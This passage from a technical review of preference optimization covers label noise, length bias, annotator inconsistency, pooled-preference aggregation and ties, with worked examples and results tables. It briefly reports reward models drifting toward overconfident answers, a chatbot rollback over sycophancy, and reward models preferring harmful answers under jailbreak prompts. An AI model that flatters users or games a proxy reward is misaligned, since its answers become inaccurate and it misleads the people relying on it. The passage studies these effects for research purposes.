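3. Train on the main dataset without the trigger, using a loss that pushes the policy away from its triggered behavior.

Write $h(x)$ for the log of the labelled winner's probability divided by the loser's, given prompt $x$. With trigger $t$, the loss in the third step is

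$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CNRPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,h_\theta(x) - \beta\,h_{\text{ref}}(x) + \alpha\,h_\theta(x+t)\big)$$

Training treats the last term as a constant. Setting α = 0 and γ = β gives ordinary DPO. When the longer response wins, the triggered policy already favors it, so the last term is positive and the pair has less influence. The term is negative when the shorter response wins, which gives the pair more influence.

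Unlike smoothing, CNRPO can correct the order of two responses, because the developer has supplied the direction of the bias. In the bread example, 38% of labels favor A under the Bradley–Terry formula above, compared with 24% under Gaussian errors. Suppose α is 0.45, as in the paper's length experiments, and the reference policy gives A and B equal probability. CNRPO then ranks A first if the triggered policy makes B more than about 3 times as likely as A.

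However, the subtraction also removes some real preferences, because the triggered policy learns from the ordinary pairs in the auxiliary dataset too. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the biased feature is independent of a response's other qualities, which is doubtful for length.

Afzali and colleagues tested CNRPO on Llama-2-7B with UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the pairs had the length bias. They used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers with those of the model before preference training.

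| Method | Win rate, 30% biased | Length in tokens | Win rate, 50% biased | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.2% | 407 | 35.5% | 418 |
| IPO | 45.2% | 372 | 43.3% | 426 |
| Conservative DPO | 33.5% | 366 | 29.4% | 361 |
| Robust DPO | 57.0% | 450 | 58.3% | 472 |
| CNRPO | 48.9% | 363 | 46.2% | 352 |

CNRPO gave the shortest answers, but robust DPO had the highest win rate and the longest answers. The length result fits the earlier algebra, in which robust DPO strengthens whatever most labels favor. The win rate is harder to interpret because the judge may favor length too. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. The test also used only 150 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 4 points.

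Conservative DPO's low win rate may not be a fair result. The paper prints the method's formula with the two weights swapped, as Nishimori and colleagues did, and the code may contain the same mistake.

In a second experiment, the team reversed safety labels in HH data at rates of 5, 10 and 15%. CNRPO's harmfulness scores were between 2.5 and 2.9, while the other methods scored between 3.2 and 4.0. When the data had both length and harmfulness biases, CNRPO again had the shortest answers (324 tokens, against 358 to 396) and the lowest harmfulness score (2.2, against 2.5 to 2.6). The paper gives no win rates for these two experiments.

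Afzali and colleagues cite ROPO but do not test it. In the bread example, ROPO's loss moved the policy further toward the biased answer, so CNRPO should do better than ROPO under a shared bias if CNRPO's examples represent that bias well.

The experiments favored CNRPO in that respect, because the team injected the same kinds of bias that it used to build the auxiliary data. The "30%" and "50%" include pairs selected for length, many of which may have had correct labels. CNRPO's settings also made the policy respond 2.5 times as strongly to reward as the DPO baseline did, so the bias term may not explain the whole difference.

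### Length and style correction

A simpler method subtracts a penalty for length from the reward. The developer can choose the size of the penalty or estimate it by regressing reward on length.

Length bias is hard to correct because longer answers often contain more useful information. Suppose 100 extra words add 0.5 points of real value on average, and annotators add another 1.0 because they like long answers. A regression on the labels finds the total effect of 1.5 but can't separate the two parts. Subtracting all of it also removes the reward for useful detail.

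Penalizing length can also change other behavior. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with length penalties of different sizes. Average response length fell from 204 tokens with no penalty to 170 with the largest. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence.

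Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When length earns less reward, training shifts toward other features that the reward model scores highly. A length penalty discourages hedging because hedging takes extra words. The answers that remain are more confident, and reward models tend to score those higher. The rise in confidence was small, though, and accuracy may have fallen partly just because shorter answers leave less room to work through a question.

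A length correction that works on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of prompt. The same team found this when it retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve to reward and length, then subtracts it. On general chatbot prompts, the average correlation between reward and length across all responses fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons four of the five reward models now favored shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, all five favored longer answers, four of them more strongly than before.

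Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking the responses that a corrected reward selects, and measuring confidence and sycophancy as well as length. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to rule out a shift to another bias.

Controlled pairs can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given feature, added the feature to the rejected response, and kept the original winner. Training on these examples reduced reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. The reduction was 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For lists and flattery, disagreement rose by about 4 to 5 points. The reward models had not favored those features more than people did, and every added example trained them to penalize the feature.

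### Inspecting a reward model's features

All of these corrections require the developer to know which bias to look for. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, search inside the reward model instead. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons, then used a sparse autoencoder to break the models' internal activity into 16,384 features. For each feature $i$, they added up its activity over all preferred responses ($h_i^+$) and all rejected ones ($h_i^-$), and calculated

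$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average total activity of a feature and keeps rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o rated the features with the largest positive or negative scores for their relevance to safety, and the team kept 32. Each preference pair then received its own score, which is high if the preferred response activates the positive features more, and the negative features less, than the rejected response does. Pairs with the lowest scores are likely to contain mistakes.

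Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score on RewardBench, a test for reward models, from 92.3 to 94.2, and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing random pairs instead gave 93.0 and 94.3, so choosing the lowest-scoring pairs added 1.2 points for the smaller model and 2.2 for the larger. Removing more than 4% did not help further.

Shi and colleagues tested only safety features. Their method is also limited against shared biases because the labels determine each feature's sign. If annotators favor long responses, a feature for length gets a positive score and counts as good. GPT-4o's rating doesn't correct this, since it measures only whether a feature is relevant. Inspection can help a developer notice that a reward model relies on length, but the developer still has to decide whether it should.

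Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered a response's win rate on Chatbot Arena by 31 points, and that the votes against refusals often favored toxic content. They relabelled the harmful examples, overriding the voters' choices. This improved safety by 37% on a newer version of RewardBench, with no loss in general performance.

### When users want longer or warmer answers

People are often right about what they want, so these tastes are not always biases. Half of the PRISM answers had 57 words or fewer, so many participants may have had good reason to prefer longer ones. At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Both figures are probably too low, because the keyword rules used to find these requests missed most of them. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers also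 gave length less weight in their later ratings. The ratings therefore reflected real wishes to some extent, and a length penalty would have worked against many of these users.

Most annotators also favour warmth. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes engaging with a person's view from deferring to it. Participants preferred receptive responses, and controlling for length barely changed the result. The preference was not limited to participants who sympathised with the person asking for advice.

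But people may like a feature such as length mainly for what usually comes with it. Longer answers often contain more information, and when Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated features such as length without improving the content, people on average slightly disliked the result. A developer can reward detail without rewarding padding.

Some Chatbot Arena voters may sincerely want a chatbot to flatter them by agreeing when they are wrong, but their votes are still errors if the policy is supposed to give accurate answers. Users' own wishes are a better guide to length and tone, though those wishes differ from person to person. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, that no single default could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

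## Biases that differ between annotators

When annotators disagree, their labels don't show why. One person may be lenient, careless or tired, or may just want a different kind of answer, and each of these affects training differently. A simple model of the score that annotator $a$ gives response $y$ separates the causes:

$$s_a(y) = r(y) + b_a + t_a(y) + e_a(y)$$

Here $r(y)$ is the part of the reward that all annotators share. Annotators can differ in four ways:

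- A lenient annotator adds the same baseline $b_a$ to every response, and a harsh one subtracts it.
- An unreliable annotator makes large random errors $e_a$, for example by skimming.
- An annotator's tastes or values $t_a$ add more to some responses than to others. A beginner may want the full-page answer about bread.
- One annotator can drift, so that any of these terms changes during a long shift or after distressing material.

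### What anchoring cancels

Wang argues that anchoring to a reference policy automatically cancels both annotators' baselines and length bias. For baselines, the cancellation is real. ADPO compares responses through a softmax, and adding a constant $c$ to every score in a group multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^c$:

$$\frac{e^{s_i+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}} = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

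The four bread responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 therefore have the same targets if a lenient annotator scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead. But baselines cancel just as well without a reference policy.

A preference for some feature of the responses does not cancel, because it adds a different amount to each response. In the earlier group of four, B's length bonus put its target above A's. ADPO's best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by its target raised to the power $\tau$. At $\tau = 1$, the ratio of B's probability to A's is about 1.6 times what it was under the reference policy. Training therefore moves the policy from the reference toward the longer answer. Wang also suggests dividing log-probabilities by length to avoid length bias, which would be unnecessary if anchoring removed that bias.

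Differences in annotators' baselines cancel only if the same annotator scores the whole group of responses. If one annotator gives response A its true score of 2 and a more lenient one gives response B a 3 instead of its true score of 1, B ranks above A. Differences in scale don't cancel even when one annotator scores the whole group, because an annotator who uses twice the range doubles every margin.

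Averaging affects unreliability, but anchoring does not. Suppose one annotator flips 5% of labels and another flips 35%, and each labels a random half of the pairs. The pooled data then have a constant flip rate of 20%, which preserves the order of the responses. But pooling wastes information. For close comparisons, giving the reliable annotator's labels more weight would help about as much as collecting 25% more data.

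### Checking whether an opinion exists

An unstable rating may mean that the annotator had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues propose several checks that compare people with themselves:

- A retest asks for a judgment of the same item later. Large swings on content that gives no reason for a preference, such as a greeting, suggest that there was no opinion.
- A framing check presents the same request in different words. A large difference suggests that the person formed an opinion on the spot, from whatever stood out.
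- An order check swaps the positions of two responses. A changed choice suggests that the person did not compare them carefully.
- A cross-item check tests whether someone's ratings of different items about the same value fit together.

An annotator who fails a retest may still have an opinion. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time has a real but weak preference, and would make the same choice twice only 62.5% of the time. Labels that pass a retest can also be wrong, because a person can apply an unusual reading of "helpful" very consistently.

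The team applied the retest to PRISM's 100-point ratings and found 136 cases in which one person gave near-duplicate exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of these involved identical responses, so some of the other differences may have been justified. In 44 cases the model was the same too, and the average gap was 35 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of these 44 cases showed no real opinion and 14 showed an opinion formed on the spot. Four suggested confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view. For example, one participant gave 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive.

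These figures don't show how common absent opinions are, because the team classified only cases with large gaps. The classification also depended on whether a researcher could imagine a stable preference about the content. The overall rate of inconsistency in PRISM is also unclear, since 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) were inconsistent in the main analysis, but 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) were inconsistent in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold.

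The check for framing effects used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One annotator gave 100 points to a request for ways to defeat a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but annotators rated it at least 15 points less harmful than the other in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. These rates may not hold for other content because they come from only seven pairs, which one researcher classified. The experiments did not test for order effects.

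For routine projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, but this gives only a rough measure of consistency. An annotator who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily do so on 55 to 95% of 20 repeated items.

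### Inconsistency that leans one way

In PluriHarms, inconsistent annotators tended to rate prompts as harmless, so their errors would not fully average out. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by dividing the variation in each annotator's ratings within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65.

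According to the paper, removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix describes simulated panels of five annotators, with ratings above 50 counted as harmful. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. If the analysis covered all 150 PluriHarms prompts, 17 changes would be about 11%, and only the combined 28 changes, about 18.7%, would come close to the reported figure. Removing inconsistent annotators may therefore change fewer verdicts than the paper reports.

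The inconsistency measure is also debatable because prompts on the same topic differ in severity. An annotator who gives a mild question about self-harm 10 points and a dangerous one 90 varies more within the topic than someone who gives both 90. The measure can therefore rate a careful annotator as less consistent than someone who reacts only to the topic. That could explain part of the link between consistency and harsh ratings.

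An annotator's general tendency to rate harshly could also contribute. People in PluriHarms rate one prompt at a time, so this tendency can't cancel out as it could if they compared two responses.

Screening out inconsistent annotators in advance would be difficult. In a statistical model of 97 annotators, demographic, political and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, which depended more on the topic than on the person. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

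### Drift within one annotator

Drift also averages out if people drift in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* considers the case where they drift the same way, for example because they all work under the same strain. Suppose a share $f$ of labels comes from annotators in an altered state, and that state raises their chance of choosing a certain kind of response by $\delta$. The chance across all labels then rises by $f\delta$, no matter how many labels there are.

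In one of the paper's examples, $f$ is 20% and $\delta$ is 15 percentage points. This changes a 50% preference to 53%, which gives a margin of 0.12 in a Bradley–Terry fit. With β at 0.1, the best policy would make the favored kind of response 3.3 times as likely relative to the other.

The paper's hypothesis is that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer responses that validate feelings at once and postpone advice. If so, this preference should grow as an annotator sees more distressing content. Testing this requires records of each annotator's labels and past exposure, which usually only companies hold. With annotator identities and timestamps, a researcher could at least look for changes in this preference within a session, after accounting for topic, model version and instructions.

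Outsiders could audit models instead. The audit would use 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety questions, and collect at least five responses per prompt from each model. It would then measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings, and how much it validates them relative to redirecting to advice. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model.

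The framework has not yet produced measurements of annotators or models, and the values of $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, which is a different kind of work. The pilot could test the measures but not the cause, because GPT-4o rather than human annotators rated the new comparisons used for Tulu's preference training.

### What pooled training learns from two groups

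Stable differences in taste cause a different problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator was. They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others:

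$$\text{BC}(y) = \text{average of } P(y \succ y') \text{ over the other responses } y'$$

The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the reward model can give each response any score. The same rule, ranking responses by total wins, put the technical response X second in an earlier example.

Suppose 60% of annotators are experienced bakers and 40% are beginners. They compare three responses. A is short, B fills a page, and C is a badly organised copy of B. The experienced bakers prefer A to B and B to C. The beginners want detail, so they prefer B to C and C to A.

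| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Pooled training ranks B first, although 60% of annotators like A best. C is nobody's first choice, but B beats it in every comparison, and this raises B's score above A's. Without C, A would rank first. The Bradley–Terry fit scores B about 0.3 higher than A, and with β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of B over A by about 20.

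The labels also omit how much each group cares. If both groups value their first, second and third choices at 2, 1 and 0, the average reward is 1.4 for B and 1.2 for A, so B ranks higher. If the beginners care only a tenth as much, the averages are 0.68 for B and 1.2 for A, so A ranks higher. The labels are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) concludes that average reward is the best target for a single policy, but that learning it requires information about the annotators.

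Pooling data from different annotators is harmless if their deviations from the average reward behave like the independent random errors described earlier. A preference for longer responses doesn't behave this way, because it affects long responses more than short ones.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the experienced bakers claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 40% and A would come first.

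Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a distribution of rewards for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, such as the standard an annotator used. They tested this on Anthropic's HH data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The responses explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone, but only 53% for the combined data. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels for which standard each annotator had used.

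Using the distributions also made the reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25% of tests. Scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. But a wide distribution can come from random error as well as from different standards, and it doesn't show which annotators hold which view.

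### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, try to learn which labels are wrong and which annotators are unreliable while training the policy. They use expectation-maximisation, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating a model. Write $\eta_a$ for the chance that a label from annotator $a$ is correct, and $p$ for the current policy's estimate that the labelled winner really is better. Training proceeds as follows:

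1. Give every annotator the same starting reliability, such as 0.9.
2. For each label, estimate the chance that it is correct:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_a}{p\,\eta_a + (1-p)(1-\eta_a)}$$

3. Train the policy with $w$ as a soft label.
4. Move each annotator's reliability toward the average $w$ of their labels, then return to the second step.

When the policy gives the labelled winner a 20% chance of being better, the label gets a weight of 0.69 if the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but 0.27 if it is 0.6. In the second case, training favors the other response. With DPO's loss, this amounts to using UDPO's noisy-label likelihood and learning a separate flip rate for each annotator from the data.

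Cao and colleagues added the method to DPO and three related losses, and trained two language models with each. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with a fixed set of alternatives, the length-adjusted win rate rose in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 points. The largest gain was for DPO on Mistral-7B, from 28.5% to 35.5%. That result depended on a starting reliability of 0.9; with 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55, the win rate was about 31%.

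These gains provide little evidence about differences between annotators, because the training data had no annotator identities and the team treated all labels as coming from one person. A second test used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. The adjusted win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B. The only baseline was plain DPO, so the test doesn't show how much the identities added.

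Cao and colleagues prove that the method recovers each annotator's true reliability, but the proof assumes that the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. If the policy has learned a bias, the method would rate annotators by how well they agree with that bias. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely in tests with artificial noise, but those tests did not include differences in taste.

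RE-PO also assumes that every pair has one underlying preference, so it can rate annotators with a minority taste as unreliable. Suppose annotators judge every pair only by length, with 70% always choosing the shorter response and 30% always choosing the longer one. The method can fit these labels perfectly by giving the majority a reliability of 1 and the minority 0. It would then treat every label from the minority as evidence for the opposite choice.

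### Learning several preference functions

Mixture models allow for more than one set of preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) introduces EM-DPO, which uses a separate policy for each type of annotator. The method estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type, trains each policy on everyone's labels weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps.

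Suppose one type of annotator chooses the shorter response 80% of the time and another type 30%, and the two are equally common. An annotator who chooses the shorter response in a single comparison has a 73% chance of belonging to the first type. For an annotator who chooses it in four of five comparisons, the chance is 94%. The method therefore requires data that identify which labels came from the same person.

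If each annotator compares only one pair, even infinitely many annotators may not be enough to identify the mixture of preferences in a population. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this using a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if nobody had any preference.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can solve this. Suppose half of the annotators like length and half dislike it equally, and each chooses among a short, a medium and a long response. With moderately strong tastes, about 44% choose the short response, 12% the medium one and 44% the long one. If nobody had a preference, each response would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues build on a 2012 econometrics theorem, which guarantees that one such choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of preferences if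 the number of people is unlimited. The theorem requires that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that responses vary widely in those features, and that preferences are unrelated to which responses a person sees.

Many varied pairs from the same person also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features in the reward. A realistic reward model could require a very large number of labels from each annotator.

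The team tested three-way choices on simulated annotators, who each made one choice. The annotators had three personality types, the first two of which were exact opposites. The table shows how often the best policy for each type predicted that type's choices.

| Training method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with a single policy | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO on pairs | 52% | 55% | 65% |
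| EM-DPO on three-way choices | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| DPO with known types and more data | 76% | 77% | 71% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposed types, but the results were still far below those with known types. In a second simulation, annotators from four countries each answered 32 survey questions. EM-DPO predicted choices better than a single policy for Britain and Pakistan, and slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico.

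Modelling groups may be unnecessary if the goal is one policy for everyone. *The Sign Estimator*, a paper at ICML 2026, changes the usual loss to focus on which response people prefer instead of how strongly they prefer it. The paper proves that this recovers the direction of the population's average preference under certain conditions, though the impossibility result rules out a guarantee for every population. The method predicted preferences better than the standard method and several that model groups, on real feedback datasets and simulated populations.

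### The data each approach needs

When annotators split 50–50 on a pair of responses, half may firmly prefer each response, or all of them may be indifferent and guessing. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that anonymous binary labels cannot distinguish these cases, so adding more annotators doesn't help. Asking the same people again can, because annotators with firm preferences would repeat their choices and guessers would do so only half the time.

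| Purpose | Annotator identities | Repeated items | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel baselines | Needed only to have one person score each group | No | Several responses per prompt |
| Estimate reliability with RE-PO | Yes, for separate estimates | No | A policy that is already fairly accurate |
| Learn tastes from pairs | Yes | No | Many varied pairs per person |
| Learn tastes from three-way choices | No | No | Responses that vary widely |
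| Detect absent opinions | Yes | Yes | Reworded or reordered copies for some checks |
| Detect drift | Yes | Helpful | Timestamps and a record of earlier tasks |

Many public datasets lack the information these methods need. The UltraFeedback-based data in the RE-PO experiments had no annotator identities, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that in most widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

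### Whether minority views should count for less

One argument for giving some annotators less weight is that their labels contain little information. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or down-weighting labels that show no real opinion, and warn that equal weighting in PluriHarms gives unstable, permissive ratings as much influence as stable ones. However, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

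The same paper gives a contrasting example. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant therefore learns to mention the grant less. This saves most users a minor annoyance but deprives a minority of information that could decide whether they can afford college. If 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, mentioning it raises the average reward by 1.2 points, yet responses that mention it lose 80% of comparisons. Down-weighting the dissenting labels would make the problem worse.

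To protect minorities, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the groups' policies into one that minimises the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the reward it loses compared with having its own policy. In their simulation with four countries, the largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. But this rule ignores group size. If two groups lose equally from getting the wrong answer, and there is no penalty for leaving the reference policy, each gets its preferred answer half the time, even if one group is 1% of the population. That may be fair when the groups disagree about tone, but not when the 1% wants help with something dangerous.

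Down-weighting annotators is easier to justify when they contradict themselves than when they contradict the majority. A person who makes the same unpopular choice on a retest probably means it, but RE-PO could treat that person as unreliable. Consistent annotators can still be wrong about facts, so factual questions need an answer key. When annotators disagree about taste, a developer can often let users state what they want instead of choosing between groups.

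## Ambiguous prompts, vague criteria and near ties

People who want the same things from a model can still label a pair differently if the task is unclear or the choice is close. Ambiguity has three main sources:

- The prompt may admit several intentions. Someone who asks why their bread failed to rise may want to rescue tonight's dough or to learn how baking works.
- The criterion may be vague. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or actionable.
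- The two responses may be about equally good, so any choice between them is close to arbitrary.

Of the three kinds of ambiguity, only near ties resemble random noise. Im and Li model uncertain judgment by dividing the reward margin by a number ω before applying the sigmoid. Setting ω to 2 lowers the better response's win rate from 95% to 82% at a margin of 3, and from 55% to 52% at a margin of 0.2. The better response still wins more often than it loses, and their guarantee for random flips carries over almost unchanged. When the prompt is ambiguous or the criteria are vague, the margin depends on how the annotator reads the task.

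Since retests can miss a vague criterion, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest asking annotators how they understood it, or testing statistically whether an item works differently across groups. If their interpretations differ, the solution is to rewrite the instructions rather than personalise the policy.

Unclear prompts are common. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 prompts from five datasets used to test language models. GPT-4o labelled only 2% as ambiguous in the narrow sense of having two meanings, but 18% as lacking essential information and 19% as asking for an opinion. Three language models unanimously labelled 53% of the prompts as needing more context.

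### Why annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied disagreement between annotators in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared each pair of responses. In HelpSteer2, a dataset from Nvidia, three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone had at most a slight preference. The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and assigned each pair one or more causes of disagreement.

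| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
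| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The shares are rough because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on causes. The style categories mix taste with vague criteria. Two annotators may disagree about length because they like different lengths, or because nobody told them whom the answer was for. The table provides little evidence about near ties, since the selection removed many of them.

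Ordinary reward models largely miss cases where annotators strongly prefer opposite responses. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap it predicted between two responses. The average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called a tie. Where annotators strongly disagreed, it was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for ties.

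### A near tie and a split reading

Soft labels, which use vote shares as targets, give almost the same target to two very different situations. The first column of the table below shows a near tie, where the short bread answer A is slightly better for everyone than the full-page answer B. In the second column, half of the annotators assume the user wants to rescue the dough and half assume the user wants to learn.

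| | Near tie | Two readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of A and B for rescuing the dough | 1.1 and 1.0 | 3 and 0 |
| Rewards of A and B for learning | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0 and 3 |
| Votes for A | 52% | 50% |
| Margin learned from soft labels | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average reward lost if everyone gets B | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Votes for A once the reading is stated | 52% | 95% or 5% |

For the near tie, a target of 52% is correct. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that at exactly 50%, the best DPO policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the two responses. If the policy picks the slightly worse answer, users lose only 0.1 points.

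Near ties can waste training effort. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns the better response a probability of 8% in a nearly tied pair and 50% in a pair with a large reward gap. The gradient weight depends only on the model's error, so it is 0.92 for the near tie, which hardly matters, and 0.5 for the important pair. To correct this, the paper weights each pair by its reward gap.

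When a prompt has two readings, the same target of about 50% averages out two strong and opposite preferences. The policy's odds between A and B don't change, and whichever answer it gives is useless to half of the users.

A compromise answer may then look best. Suppose a half-page answer C is worth 2 points under either reading. In pooled comparisons, C beats each of A and B 57% of the time, which gives it a margin of 0.3. With β at 0.1, training multiplies its odds against each of them by about 20. C is the best single answer, since A and B are worth only 1.5 on average. But each user could have had an answer worth 3 instead of 2.

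### Several acceptable answers

Some questions have more than one good answer even after everyone understands them. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence date. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. If a preference pair contains both answers, one of them has to be the loser.

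Their study gave 20 Malaysian participants 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Three participants judged each prompt's three responses, and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard other responses that most participants accepted. For example, one prompt was about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response that gave pragmatic advice, but two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations.

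Picking winners also distorted which responses looked popular. The responses in position A won 57 prompts, those in B won 36 and those in C won 14, yet they had majority approval on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. The way the analysis broke ties may explain part of this distortion. No response had a unique lead on 44 prompts, and giving those ties to the first response listed would favor A.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and random acceptance at that rate would still have left about 80% of prompts with two or more majority-approved responses. Their written reasons are better evidence, because they show that some of the discarded answers reflected a coherent local or practical point of view.

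Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a Bradley–Terry fit does give runners-up a score. But training can still make runners-up much less likely. If people forced to choose between two acceptable answers pick the first 55% of the time, the best policy at a β of 0.1 multiplies the first answer's odds over the second by 7.4.

### Recording ties and strength of preference

One remedy is to let annotators declare a tie. The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, adds a threshold α below which people can't tell two options apart. For a reward margin $m$ in favor of A,

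$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, about 1.1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. In the bread example, annotators would then declare a tie about 50% of the time in the near-tie case but only 11% of the time under two readings, so the tie option reveals a difference that binary votes hide.

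The paper builds this model into DPO and tests it on translation and summarisation. For translation, each nearly tied pair consisted of the two outputs with the closest scores on an automatic quality measure. Adding these pairs to the training data for plain DPO, with the slightly better output as the winner, made the policy worse. The tie-aware version performed about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and it stayed closer to the reference policy.

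A model trained with DPO only on clear translation pairs, with near ties left out, often strongly preferred one of two equally good translations. At a β of 0.1, its margins on new, nearly tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the tie-aware version.

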